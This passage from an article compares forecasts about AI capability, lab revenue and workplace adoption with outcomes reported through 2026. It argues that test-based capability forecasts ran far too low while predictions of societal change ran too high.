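| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
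| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | not large (most forecasters) | not large |

The first three forecasts concern capability, and their errors are large. Todd did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030, but AI reached that score more than three years earlier. The median researcher's forecast about open problems was off by 28 years.

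Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Even *AI 2027* was too low, predicting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of this year may prove too high. But revenue is a poor guide to how many people use AI, because a few customers can spend a great deal. Someone who used $2,400 of AI every working day, like the median OpenAI researcher in October, would spend as much in a year as 2,500 people with $20 monthly subscriptions.

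The forecast of workplace use was much closer. Todd predicts that AI will help with 12% of work tasks by 2027. If that means the end of the year, a logistic curve from 5.7% grows at a rate of 0.41 a year and takes about eleven years to go from 10% to 90%, assuming a ceiling of 100%. At that rate, going from 4% to 5.7% takes about eleven months, so forecasters also underestimated how fast workplaces would adopt AI, but by months rather than years. This is only one question, asked over a short period, and people usually still do the tasks that AI helps with.

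Older predictions show a similar split. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described what AI would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but his predictions about society went in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has accepted. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since hired 55% more radiologists and now uses more than 250 AI models, according to the magazine Prospect.

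One explanation, from Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is that the tasks easiest to turn into a test are the least like complicated professional work. A forecaster who knew this year's test scores in advance could still have overestimated how much AI would change an office.

The sceptics' predictions about capability also look less secure. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. That prediction has held so far, but the gap has narrowed in a regular contest between professional forecasters and AI systems. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in spring 2025. By summer 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, well within chance, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

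Long-range surveys are even harder to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey.

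The 69-year gap between those dates shows how strongly a question's wording affects the answers. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both. The gap therefore doesn't estimate how long adoption will take, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment.
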